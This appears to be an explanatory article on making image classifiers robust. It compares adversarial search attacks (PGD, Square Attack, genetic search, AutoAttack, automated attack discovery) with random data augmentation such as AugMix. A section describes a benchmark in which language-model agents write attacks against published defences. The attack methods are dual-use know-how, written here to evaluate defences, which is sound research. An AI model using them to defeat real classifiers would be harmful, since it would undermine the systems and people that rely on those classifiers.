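# Search-based adversarial attacks and data augmentation as ways to make image classifiers robust

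## What it means for an image classifier to be robust

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". It is robust to the extent that its label stays correct when the picture changes in a way that doesn't affect the right answer, such as through a little noise, a slight rotation, fog, or a different camera. Classifiers that do very well on ordinary test images often do badly on images changed in these ways. Engineers can improve them in two broad ways, by training on images altered at random, which is data augmentation, or by searching for alterations that the classifier gets wrong and training on those, which is adversarial training. How the two compare depends heavily on what "robust" means, and researchers have not always used the word carefully. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness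 to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, complained that many papers used it only for resistance to deliberate attack.

### Classifiers, losses and datasets

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, written together as θ. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard set-up, in which the last step of the chain produces one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The class with the highest probability is the prediction.

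Training uses a loss, L(θ, x, y), to measure how wrong a network with weights θ is about an image x with correct label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the average loss over a training set of labeled images. The designer wants the average loss to be low on images the classifier will be used on later. Nobody can compute that average, so designers estimate it on a separate test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly.

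Most results on this subject come from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The version of ImageNet that researchers normally use has a thousand classes, around 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images, which serve as the test set. At a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, an ImageNet image consists of about 150,000 numbers.

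Hendrycks and Dietterich built a damaged copy of each. ImageNet-C consists of the ImageNet validation images after 15 kinds of computer-generated corruption:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness;
- digital: changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each comes at five severities, for 75 versions in all, and CIFAR-10-C does the same for the CIFAR-10 test images. Researchers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the aim is to test how a classifier copes with damage that is new to it. To score a classifier on one corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early neural network. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions,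 expressed as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, but it also makes far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how far each network's accuracy dropped from its own clean level, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

### Perturbation sets and robust accuracy

A claim that a classifier withstands small changes must specify which changes count. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) assigns each image a set S of allowed perturbations. An adversarial example is then an image that the classifier misclassifies after a perturbation from S, even though the correct label has not changed.

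Most of the literature defines the set by a norm, a measure of the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses the customary limits for CIFAR-10, which are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 128/255 in the ℓ2 norm. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 before they are rescaled to the range 0 to 1, so the first limit lets each of an image's 3,072 values move by up to eight brightness steps. The second lets one value move by half its range, or all of them together by a little over two steps each. Changes within either limit are hard to see, but both sets are enormous. With whole brightness steps, the ℓ∞ set around one CIFAR-10 image holds up to 17 to the power 3,072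 images, a number with almost 3,800 digits.

A norm is a convenient but imperfect stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, point out that a small rotation hardly alters how a picture looks but can change most of its pixel values by a lot. Their perturbation set consists of rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width or height. The perturbations in any set must leave the image's label correct, but sometimes they don't. *SwordBench* (2026), an evaluation that draws on ImageNet-C, leaves out the highest severity because the damage often hides the object. We can learn little about a classifier from its errors on such images.

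Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated perturbation set. An image counts as lost if even one alteration causes an error. When the set's size is a 3,800-digit number, nobody can check every member, so the attack is a search, commonly by projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the slope of the loss uphill, or by AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. Because a search can miss alterations that cause errors, measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. Partly for this reason, the public leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) lists clean and robust accuracy side by side. Its top CIFAR-10 entry in early 2021, for the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack, a gap of about a quarter of the test set. A different evaluation then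 lowered the robust accuracy to 66.56%, a change of two images in ten thousand.

### Changed images and different images

A classifier can also make errors on unaltered images when the images it is given in use come from a different source than its training images, such as another camera, another country, or another team that collected and selected the photographs. This is called distribution shift. There is no original image to compare with and no set of altered versions to search, so researchers collect new labelled photographs and count the errors. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to ordinary training's assumption that the data in use follow the same distribution as the training data. Biased collection often breaks this assumption. Classifiers with higher clean accuracy also tend to do better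 on new photographs, so some studies report effective robustness, which is the accuracy on new photographs beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

The corruption benchmarks sit somewhat awkwardly between the two. Every picture in ImageNet-C is an altered version of a known one, as in a perturbation set, yet nobody searches for the worst version, and a test set full of fog and blur is also a shifted distribution. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted in principle by how often each occurs in the world. They contrast it with adversarial robustness, the lowest accuracy over all changes within a small budget. (As they write the formula, one and the same change would have to serve for every image. The usual definition lets the attacker pick a new change for each image, which is a harder test.)

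### Three training objectives

The distinction between average and worst case also applies to training. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) puts the three main objectives into one notation, which the table below uses for a training set of N images. In the table, t is an alteration, t(x) is the altered image, and E is an average over random draws. The worst-of-k row is a fourth objective, intermediate between those in the rows above and below it.

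| Method | What training makes as small as possible |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (1/N) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) |
| Random augmentation | (1/N) Σᵢ E[ L(θ, t(xᵢ), yᵢ) ], for t drawn at random from S |
| Worst-of-k | (1/N) Σᵢ E[ the largest of L(θ, t₁(xᵢ), yᵢ), …, L(θ, tₖ(xᵢ), yᵢ) ], for k random draws from S |
| Adversarial training | (1/N) Σᵢ (the largest L(θ, t(xᵢ), yᵢ) over all t in S) |

All four average over images, but they differ in what they compute for each image. In random augmentation, rare alterations that cause a high loss have little effect because they are averaged with many harmless ones. In adversarial training, a single such alteration determines the image's loss.

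Worst-of-k lies between these. With k = 1 it is random augmentation. Another draw can never lower the largest loss, so for fixed weights the objective cannot fall as k grows, and it can never exceed the maximum over all of S. On a finite set of alterations it approaches that maximum as k increases. (On a continuous set, random draws may never hit an isolated worst point, so the limit may be slightly lower, as Robey and colleagues discuss.) Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on this objective in *MaxUp* and describe it as a lightweight form of adversarial training.

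How close the worst of k draws comes to the true worst case depends heavily on the size of the space. Gong and colleagues analyze Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. Some draws raise the loss and others lower it, so the first-order effects cancel in the average, leaving a change of order σ². Taking the worst of k draws prevents this cancellation and adds a term proportional to the steepness of the loss around the image, with a factor that grows like σ√(log k).

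Taking the worst of k random draws increases the loss only slowly as k grows. On a CIFAR-10 image, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a typical length of σ times the square root of 3,072, or about 55σ. To first order, a change of that length in the direction of steepest increase raises the loss by 55σ times the steepness. The worst of ten random draws raises it by about 1.5σ times the steepness on average, and the worst of a million by about 4.9σ times the steepness. In the space of all pixel changes, worst-of-k therefore stays much closer to random noise than to the worst case for any practical k. Rotations and shifts have only three adjustable numbers between them, so a handful of draws gets much closer to the worst case.

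### Eight errors in 775

Engstrom and colleagues search a grid of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles of rotation, which gives 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 alterations of each image. A classifier might label a picture correctly under 767 of them and wrongly under the other 8.

One random draw hits an error with probability 8/775, about 1%. Ten independent draws hit at least one with probability 1 − (767/775)¹⁰, about 10%. It takes 67 draws to have an even chance of hitting an error and 289 to have a 95% chance. A search through the whole grid always finds one. If every image in the test set were like this one, the classifier would have 99% accuracy under random alteration and a worst-case accuracy of zero.

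In real test sets, Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had only a few alterations that caused errors, while a sizeable minority were misclassified under at least a fifth of the alterations in the grid. One of their CIFAR-10 classifiers, trained with random rotations and shifts, correctly classified 90.92% of test images when each had one random alteration, and 58.90% when they searched the full grid for alterations that caused errors.

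The difference between random and adversarial perturbations is larger with pixel noise, as the slow growth above would suggest. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, after ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 94.85%. On the images it had classified correctly, it stayed correct for 97.64% of random perturbations of at most 0.03 per pixel value (nearly 8/255). Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 0.0%.

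Robey and colleagues propose a middle ground, which counts an image as lost only if more than a fraction ρ of the alterations cause an error. The picture with errors on 8 of 775 alterations is lost at ρ = 1% but not at ρ = 2%. On a finite grid, setting ρ to zero gives the worst-case count.

### Who chooses the alteration

Both figures matter because alterations can arise in different ways. Someone who wants a face-recognition system to fail will search for the one alteration that works, and the 99% offers no protection against that person. A camera on a bumpy road produces tilts and blurs more or less at random, so the share of alterations that cause errors is closer to what its owner needs to know.

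Some researchers conclude that average-case robustness deserves more attention. *PRBench* argues that many applications need only keep the risk of error below some threshold. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) even give the most extreme adversarial examples less weight in training, because they aim for a low probability of error over random perturbations. The argument is reasonable for systems that nobody attacks, but calculating an average requires a distribution, and developers usually have to guess how often fog, tilt or sensor noise will occur in use. Even a 1% error rate also means a thousand errors a day for a system that handles 100,000 images a day.

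A worst-case figure requires choosing which changes belong in S, but not guessing how often each one occurs. It doesn't cover changes outside S. For example, Engstrom and colleagues found that classifiers trained to withstand small ℓ∞ changes were no more robust than ordinary ones to rotations and shifts.

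## How search finds small changes that cause errors

A computer can easily check all 775 rotations and shifts in a grid, but it cannot check every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value, so a search of that set has to choose which changes to try. It usually does this using the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Training uses the same kind of gradient to adjust the weights so that the loss falls, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixel values so that the loss rises.

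### Projected gradient descent

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by the full budget ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. PGD takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. For an ℓ∞ budget the update is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

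where xᵗ is the altered image after t steps, ∇ₓ L is the gradient, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which replaces an image outside the perturbation set with the nearest one inside it. With a budget of 8/255, a run goes as follows.

1. Add a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255 to each pixel value.
2. Run the network forward on the current image to get the loss, and backward to get the gradient.
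3. Keep only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and move each pixel value by α (say 2/255) in that direction.
4. Return any value that is now more than 8/255 from its original to that limit, and any value outside the range 0 to 1 to the end of the range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. If the label is still correct, restart from another random point.

A pixel with brightness 100, for example, may move between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and its gradient stays positive, two steps raise it to 107 and then 109, and the projection returns it to 108.

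The attack can discard the size of the gradient under an ℓ∞ limit because the limit applies to each pixel value separately. Even a value with a tiny gradient can change by the full amount without reducing how much the others can change. An ℓ2 limit applies to all the changes combined, so the attack steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length.

PGD can get stuck at a local peak, because the loss has many of them within the perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues investigated this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The peaks it reached were about as far apart as randomly chosen points, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks, though they acknowledged that isolated higher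 ones might exist.

### The linear example

The advantage of a search over random noise is easiest to calculate for a classifier that multiplies each of an image's 3,072 values by a weight and adds the products. Suppose the classifier chooses between two classes and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01.

An attacker who can change each value by at most 8/255 moves every value by that full amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Each change shifts the score by 8/255 × 0.01, or about 0.00031, in the same direction. Together, the 3,072 changes shift the score by about 0.96.

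If each value instead changes by the same amount but with a random sign, most of the contributions cancel. The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances, so the typical size of the total is √3,072 (about 55.4) times one contribution, not 3,072 times. The score therefore typically moves by about 0.017. The searched change has about 55 times the effect, although no pixel value moves further.

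If the score is the logarithm of the odds between the two classes, as in logistic regression, the change found by search lowers a 70% probability for the correct class to 47%, so the classifier picks the wrong class. A typical random change moves the probability by less than half a percentage point.

With n inputs and weights of equal size, the effect of the searched change grows like n and the effect of the random change grows like √n, so their ratio grows like √n. The ratio doesn't depend on the budget or the overall scale of the weights. For an ImageNet image with about 150,000 values, it is nearly 390. In general, the ratio is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, which is smaller when a few weights are much larger than the rest. As with Gaussian noise, drawing more random changes helps little. Even the worst of a million sign patterns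 would move the score by only about 0.085.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that searched changes cause errors because neural networks behave too much like linear functions. For a truly linear model, their single step is the worst possible change within the limit set for each pixel. A logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate after the step changed each pixel value by 0.25. That is a large change, though people can still read the digits.

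The linear explanation fits deep networks less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks behave along straight lines through the space of images, and found significantly more bends in the gradient-sign direction than in random directions. This contradicts the assumption that an image and its adversarial example lie on the same linear piece. Many small contributions can still add up if the slopes don't reverse too quickly, but a gradient computed at the original image becomes less reliable farther from that image. This is a good reason to take several steps and recompute the gradient at each one.

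### Searching without gradients

Computing a gradient requires access to the network's weights. An attacker using a classifier through a web service sees only its outputs, and some defences include steps, such as rounding or JPEG compression, that have no useful gradient. A grid search is enough for rotations and shifts, but larger perturbation sets need a search that uses the results of earlier attempts to choose what to try next.

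In the linear example, a search can start from any pattern of signs, flip one sign at a time, and keep each flip that moves the score in the desired direction. After 3,072 trials, every sign is right and the score has moved by the full 0.96. A million patterns drawn independently reach less than a tenth of that. Most of the advantage comes from keeping partial progress, and a gradient is a very fast way to make that progress.

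*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) builds a search on this principle that needs only the classifier's score for each class. Successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually change almost every pixel value by the maximum allowed, ε, so the ℓ∞ version considers only changes of +ε or −ε. It begins by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, in random colours. At each iteration it picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, sets all the changes inside the square to +ε or all to −ε. It keeps the new square if this reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, and discards it otherwise. The squares start at 5% of the image's area, about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, and get smaller on a fixed schedule.

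The shape matters because convolutional networks process an image through small square filters, and a square block of changed pixels completely fills more of these filters than scattered pixels do. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on an ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05, nearly 13/255. The attack caused an error on every image the network had first classified correctly, after an average of 73 queries. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs also succeeded every time, but took 401 queries on average. On another ImageNet network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the opening stripes alone caused errors on at least half of the images.

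Genetic search keeps several candidates at once. It alters some of them at random (mutation), swaps parts between them (crossover), and copies the best into the next generation. Echim, Preda and colleagues (2025), in *IGAff*, applied it to affine transformations, which are combinations of rotation, shift, scaling and shear. Their genetic attack runs for seven generations with three candidates. Each mutation rotates the image by up to 3 degrees, shifts and rescales it by up to 5%, shears it slightly, and adds noise. Crossover exchanges the top rows of two candidates. A simpler attack in the same study draws seven random affine transformations of the original and keeps the one with the highest loss, which is essentially worst-of-k with k = 7. (As printed, the algorithm seems to compare whole batches of images, a weaker choice than taking the worst transformation for each image.)

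On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a vision transformer's accuracy fell from 85.42% on clean images to 81.20% under the simple attack and 30.77% under the genetic attack. The genetic search does not account for the whole difference, because the genetic attack also allows a much larger set of perturbations. Each mutation brightens pixel values by random amounts of up to 0.1 (about 25/255), and no projection limits the total change over several generations. Its results are therefore not comparable with those for a perturbation budget of 8/255.

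### Masked gradients

A defence can also make the gradient useless without removing the errors, which researchers call gradient masking. Rounding alone can cause it. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. If a network's scores are large enough, the computer rounds that probability to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0, so PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 would have this effect without changing any predicted labels.

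Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, and that PGD was ineffective against it. Dividing the network's scores by a constant before the attack gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

In 2018 masking was common in published defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences, none with a mathematical guarantee, from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients in one of three forms, each of which had a remedy:

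- Some defences process the image with an operation that has no usable derivative. The attacker runs the real operation forward, but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient backward. If the operation hardly changes the image, the approximation can be to leave it out.
- Others alter each input at random, so that one gradient is a poor estimate. The attacker averages gradients over many random draws.
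- A third group passes the image through a long chain of repeated computations, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the chain.

With these methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses that mask gradients completely and the other partially. Accuracy fell to 5% or less for five of the seven. Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, which does not mask gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

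They also listed five warning signs of masked gradients. Gradients are probably masked if a single-step attack does better than one with many steps, if an attack that doesn't use gradients does better than one that uses them, or if random sampling finds errors where a gradient search finds none. It is also suspicious if an attack with an unlimited budget fails to bring accuracy to zero, or if a larger budget does not raise the success rate. Other researchers began to treat a defence with none of these signs as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the signs do not cover every case of masking, so a defence can show none of them and still mask its gradients.

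A search without gradients is a sensible check even when gradients are available. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist ℓ∞ changes, and Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked it with ℓ2 changes of length up to 2.5. PGD with 100 restarts reduced its accuracy to 36.0%, while one run of the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. Using only PGD would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by more than 33 percentage points.

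### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that would not depend on how skilfully each researcher tuned an attack. Their AutoAttack runs four searches with fixed settings and counts an image as lost if any of them finds an error:

- APGD with cross-entropy is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It takes 100 steps from a single start.
- APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
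- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of the highest loss within a limit. It too aims at nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack gets one run of 5,000 queries.

APGD starts with steps twice the size of the perturbation budget so that it can explore the whole set of allowed perturbations. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found so far has stopped rising. After each halving, it continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

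The difference of logits ratio prevents the rounding problem described above. If z_y is the network's score for the correct class before the softmax, the basic form of the loss is

−(z_y − highest score of any other class) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The loss is negative while the image is correctly classified and positive once another class wins. Multiplying all the scores by a constant scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the loss stays the same. The version that aims at a chosen wrong class uses that class's score in the numerator and a slightly different denominator.

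Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers. For all but one, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. The table lists the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under each search, with nearly equal budgets of 8/255 or 0.031. The first row is the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and the others are named after their lead developers.

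| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logits ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the Mądry network, the three gradient-based searches give nearly the same accuracy. The combined accuracy is slightly lower than for any single search because different searches succeed on different images. The other rows show why one search is not enough. On the Pang network, APGD finds almost no errors with cross-entropy but finds an error on every image with the logits ratio. FAB finds no errors on the Xiao network, while Square Attack reduces its accuracy to about a fifth.

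Croce and Hein chose the four searches in AutoAttack's fixed ensemble before seeing the defences it would test, so it may miss errors when a defence has an unusual component. Finding those errors may require a different loss, a substitute for one of the network's layers, or much more computing time. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

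### Searching for the attack itself

Experts usually respond to an unusual defence by designing an attack specifically for it, called an adaptive attack. Several groups have tried to automate parts of this work by treating the choice of attack as another search problem.

In *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2021) searched for sequences of attacks in which each attack starts from the image that the previous one produced. Their pool has 32 operations, including one that does nothing. Each attack can use one of eight strengths and one of eight numbers of steps. The seven operations available for ℓ∞ budgets alone give (8 × 8 × 7)³, or almost 90 million, sequences of three. They used a genetic algorithm to look for sequences that leave the classifier with low accuracy and need few gradient computations.

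In the opening example from Mao and colleagues, the better of two single attacks, one spatial and one using the fast gradient sign method, reduces the classifier's accuracy to 65%. Running both separately and counting a success if either works reduces it to 56%, and applying one after the other reduces it to 30%. Some of that gain comes from allowing a wider range of changes, because an image with both a spatial change and a pixel change belongs to neither of the original perturbation sets. Under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, the method projects the image back to the overall limit between attacks. The improvement over AutoAttack is then much smaller, at most about one percentage point according to *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021). The main benefit under such limits may be speed, as Mao and colleagues report attacks six times faster than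 AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) also automates the choice of attacks, building new ensembles from AutoAttack's components.

Yao and colleagues also let the search change the network that the attack works on. Their tool first tries removing layers, or replacing them with smooth approximations when it computes gradients, and keeps the version that is easiest to attack. It then tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images. It keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images, and repeats until one attack remains. The tool runs this search twice more, concentrating on the images that are still correctly classified, to produce a sequence of three attacks. It uses the modified network to create each altered image, but counts the image as a success only if the original network also misclassifies it.

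On ten of the 24 defences tested, the tool found errors on an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of images compared with AutoAttack. The largest gain was on a defence by Stutz and colleagues that can reject suspicious inputs. Its robust accuracy was 77.64% under AutoAttack, 39.54% under sequences of three discovered attacks, and 26.87% under sequences of eight, which is below the 31.6% that human-designed attacks had reached.

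On five leading adversarially trained networks, which had no special component to work around, though, the tool never lowered the accuracy measured by AutoAttack by more than 0.08 percentage points. A fixed ensemble of attacks thus seems much more trustworthy for a plain network with improved training than for one with added defensive components, at least when judged against the techniques known in 2021. The tool can only recombine techniques that people have put into it. On another defence with a detector, it left accuracy at 3.07%, while an attack designed by experts reduced it to zero.

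*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) broke well-known attacks into interchangeable parts: four losses, three ways of weighting the gradient, three norms, four optimizers, and two optional features, a random start and a change of variables. These combine into 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. Each attack was compared, on seven datasets, with an ideal attacker who always picks the best attack for each budget. Which attacks came close to this ideal depended strongly on the dataset, the limits on the attacker, and whether the network had undergone adversarial training, so a ranking of attacks from one setting is weak evidence about another. The advantage of a single component could also depend on the other components.

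### Language models as attackers

Yao's tool chooses from predefined options, but a language model can, in principle, read a defence's code and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this worked as of March 2025. It used 51 implementations of real defences from research code, and 24 from a self-study course that re-implements published defences as clean exercises. For each defence, an agent (a language model that can run code and react to the results) had to alter 1,000 images within a fixed ℓ∞ limit. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered images fell below half its clean accuracy.

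The agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. (The paper's text counts six of the 51 real defences as broken, while a figure caption counts nine.) The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the real defences (11, or about 21%) but fewer of the exercises (54%).

The agents worked in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable, so that it could compute a gradient. It then carried out a working single-step attack on 13 and a working PGD attack on 11. It had therefore failed on 29 defences before it could compute a gradient. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Most of the gap between exercises and real defences therefore seems to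 come from the difficulty of working with messy code, not from the strength of the defences. Language models have become much better at long programming tasks since early 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to what an agent could break today.

### What a search proves

Anyone can verify the result of a successful search. They can run the classifier once to confirm that the label is wrong, subtract the original image from the changed one to confirm that the change is within the budget, and look at the changed image to confirm that the correct label still applies. They don't need to know how the attacker found it. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to break a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can work.

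A failed search establishes much less than a successful one, and computing time alone can change the result. Yao and colleagues attacked a variant of the Xiao network with a budget of 4/255. With their usual limit of three seconds per image for each attack, the network's robust accuracy was 63.56%, close to the 64.91% measured with AutoAttack. When they raised the limit to 30 seconds, keeping the same network and perturbation set, robust accuracy fell to 17.70%.

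Running a search on two sets of perturbations, one contained in the other, can also reveal that it misses errors. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) limited the sum of all changes to an image (the ℓ1 norm), then also capped the change to each value. Every perturbation that satisfies the cap is also allowed without it, so the cap cannot create new errors. Yet on an ImageNet vision transformer, an ℓ1 version of APGD succeeded on 63.50% of images without the cap and 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. The uncapped search must have missed errors on at least 3.75% of the images. Shirian and colleagues attribute such reversals to the search's limited computation.

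Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one MNIST network with a budget of 0.3, Croce and Hein cite a proof that at least 93.32% of the test images have no adversarial example within the budget. The network still classified 93.96% of the images correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are 0.64 percentage points apart. In 2020, networks with such proofs could not match the measured robustness of adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

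## What random data augmentation does

Random augmentation involves no search, so its benefit depends mainly on which alterations the designer includes in the pool and how closely they resemble the damage in images the classifier later receives.

### What each family alters

Crops and flips are the mildest augmentations. The usual version on CIFAR-10 adds a four-pixel border, cuts out a 32 by 32 window at a random position, and mirrors half of the images. The object moves by up to four pixels in each direction, while its colours and textures stay the same. Nearly all training includes this step, so the "ordinary" networks in the corruption comparisons below were already trained with it.

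Patching and mixing methods make larger changes. Cutout blanks out a square, often 16 by 16 pixels on CIFAR-10 (a quarter of the image), so that the classifier cannot depend on one part of the object. MixUp draws a share s between 0 and 1 and blends two training images and their labels into the image s·x₁ + (1 − s)·x₂ with the target s·y₁ + (1 − s)·y₂. With s = 0.7, blending a cat image with a truck image gives the target 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "truck". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights their labels by the area each image covers. The random-augmentation objective given earlier changes the image but keeps the label fixed, whereas MixUp and CutMix change both.

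Random policies draw from a list of ordinary image-editing operations, such as rotation, shear and posterizing, which reduces the number of brightness levels. An early method, AutoAugment, used a compute-intensive search to find the combinations that gave the best clean accuracy. RandAugment replaced most of that search with a single strength setting for all operations. TrivialAugment, which is simpler still, applies one random operation at a random strength to each image.

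Other augmentation methods use neural networks to produce the training images. Some distort or repaint photographs, and others generate new pictures of a given class.

### AugMix

Applying many operations in a row produces varied images, but they soon stop looking like the original. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, instead ran several short chains of operations side by side and averaged the results. Their pool has nine operations, five geometric and four that alter colours. The procedure for an image x is:

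1. Draw three weights that add up to 1, with every such triple equally likely (a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters equal to 1).
2. For each of three chains, draw three operations. With equal probability, apply the first, the first two, or all three to the original image. Operations that come in different strengths, such as rotation, get a random one.
3. Multiply each of the three resulting images by its weight and add them up.
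4. Draw a number m between 0 and 1, and blend the sum with the original: m·x + (1 − m)·(weighted sum).

If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and m is 0.4, the original image makes up 40% of the final image, and the three chains contribute 30%, 18% and 12%. On average, the original makes up half of the blend.

The method also adds a term to the loss. At each step, the program makes two independent AugMix versions of the image and computes the network's class probabilities for the original (p₀) and the two versions (p₁ and p₂). With M as the average of the three, training minimizes

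L(p₀, y) + λ · ⅓ [ KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) ]

where KL(p‖M) is the sum over classes of p·ln(p/M), and λ sets the weight of the added term. This term, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when the three predictions agree and cannot exceed ln 3, or about 1.1. If a two-class network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the original, 0.9 on one version and 0.3 on the other, the divergence is about 0.19. The correct label enters only through the original image. The altered versions affect training only through the penalty for disagreement.

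The table gives error rates from 2019, averaged over four network architectures. For AutoAugment, Hendrycks and colleagues removed the operations that overlap with the test corruptions.

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.4% | 29.0% |
| Cutout | 4.9% | 30.2% |
| CutMix | 5.0% | 30.3% |
| AutoAugment | 5.0% | 26.0% |
| MixUp | 5.2% | 23.5% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% |

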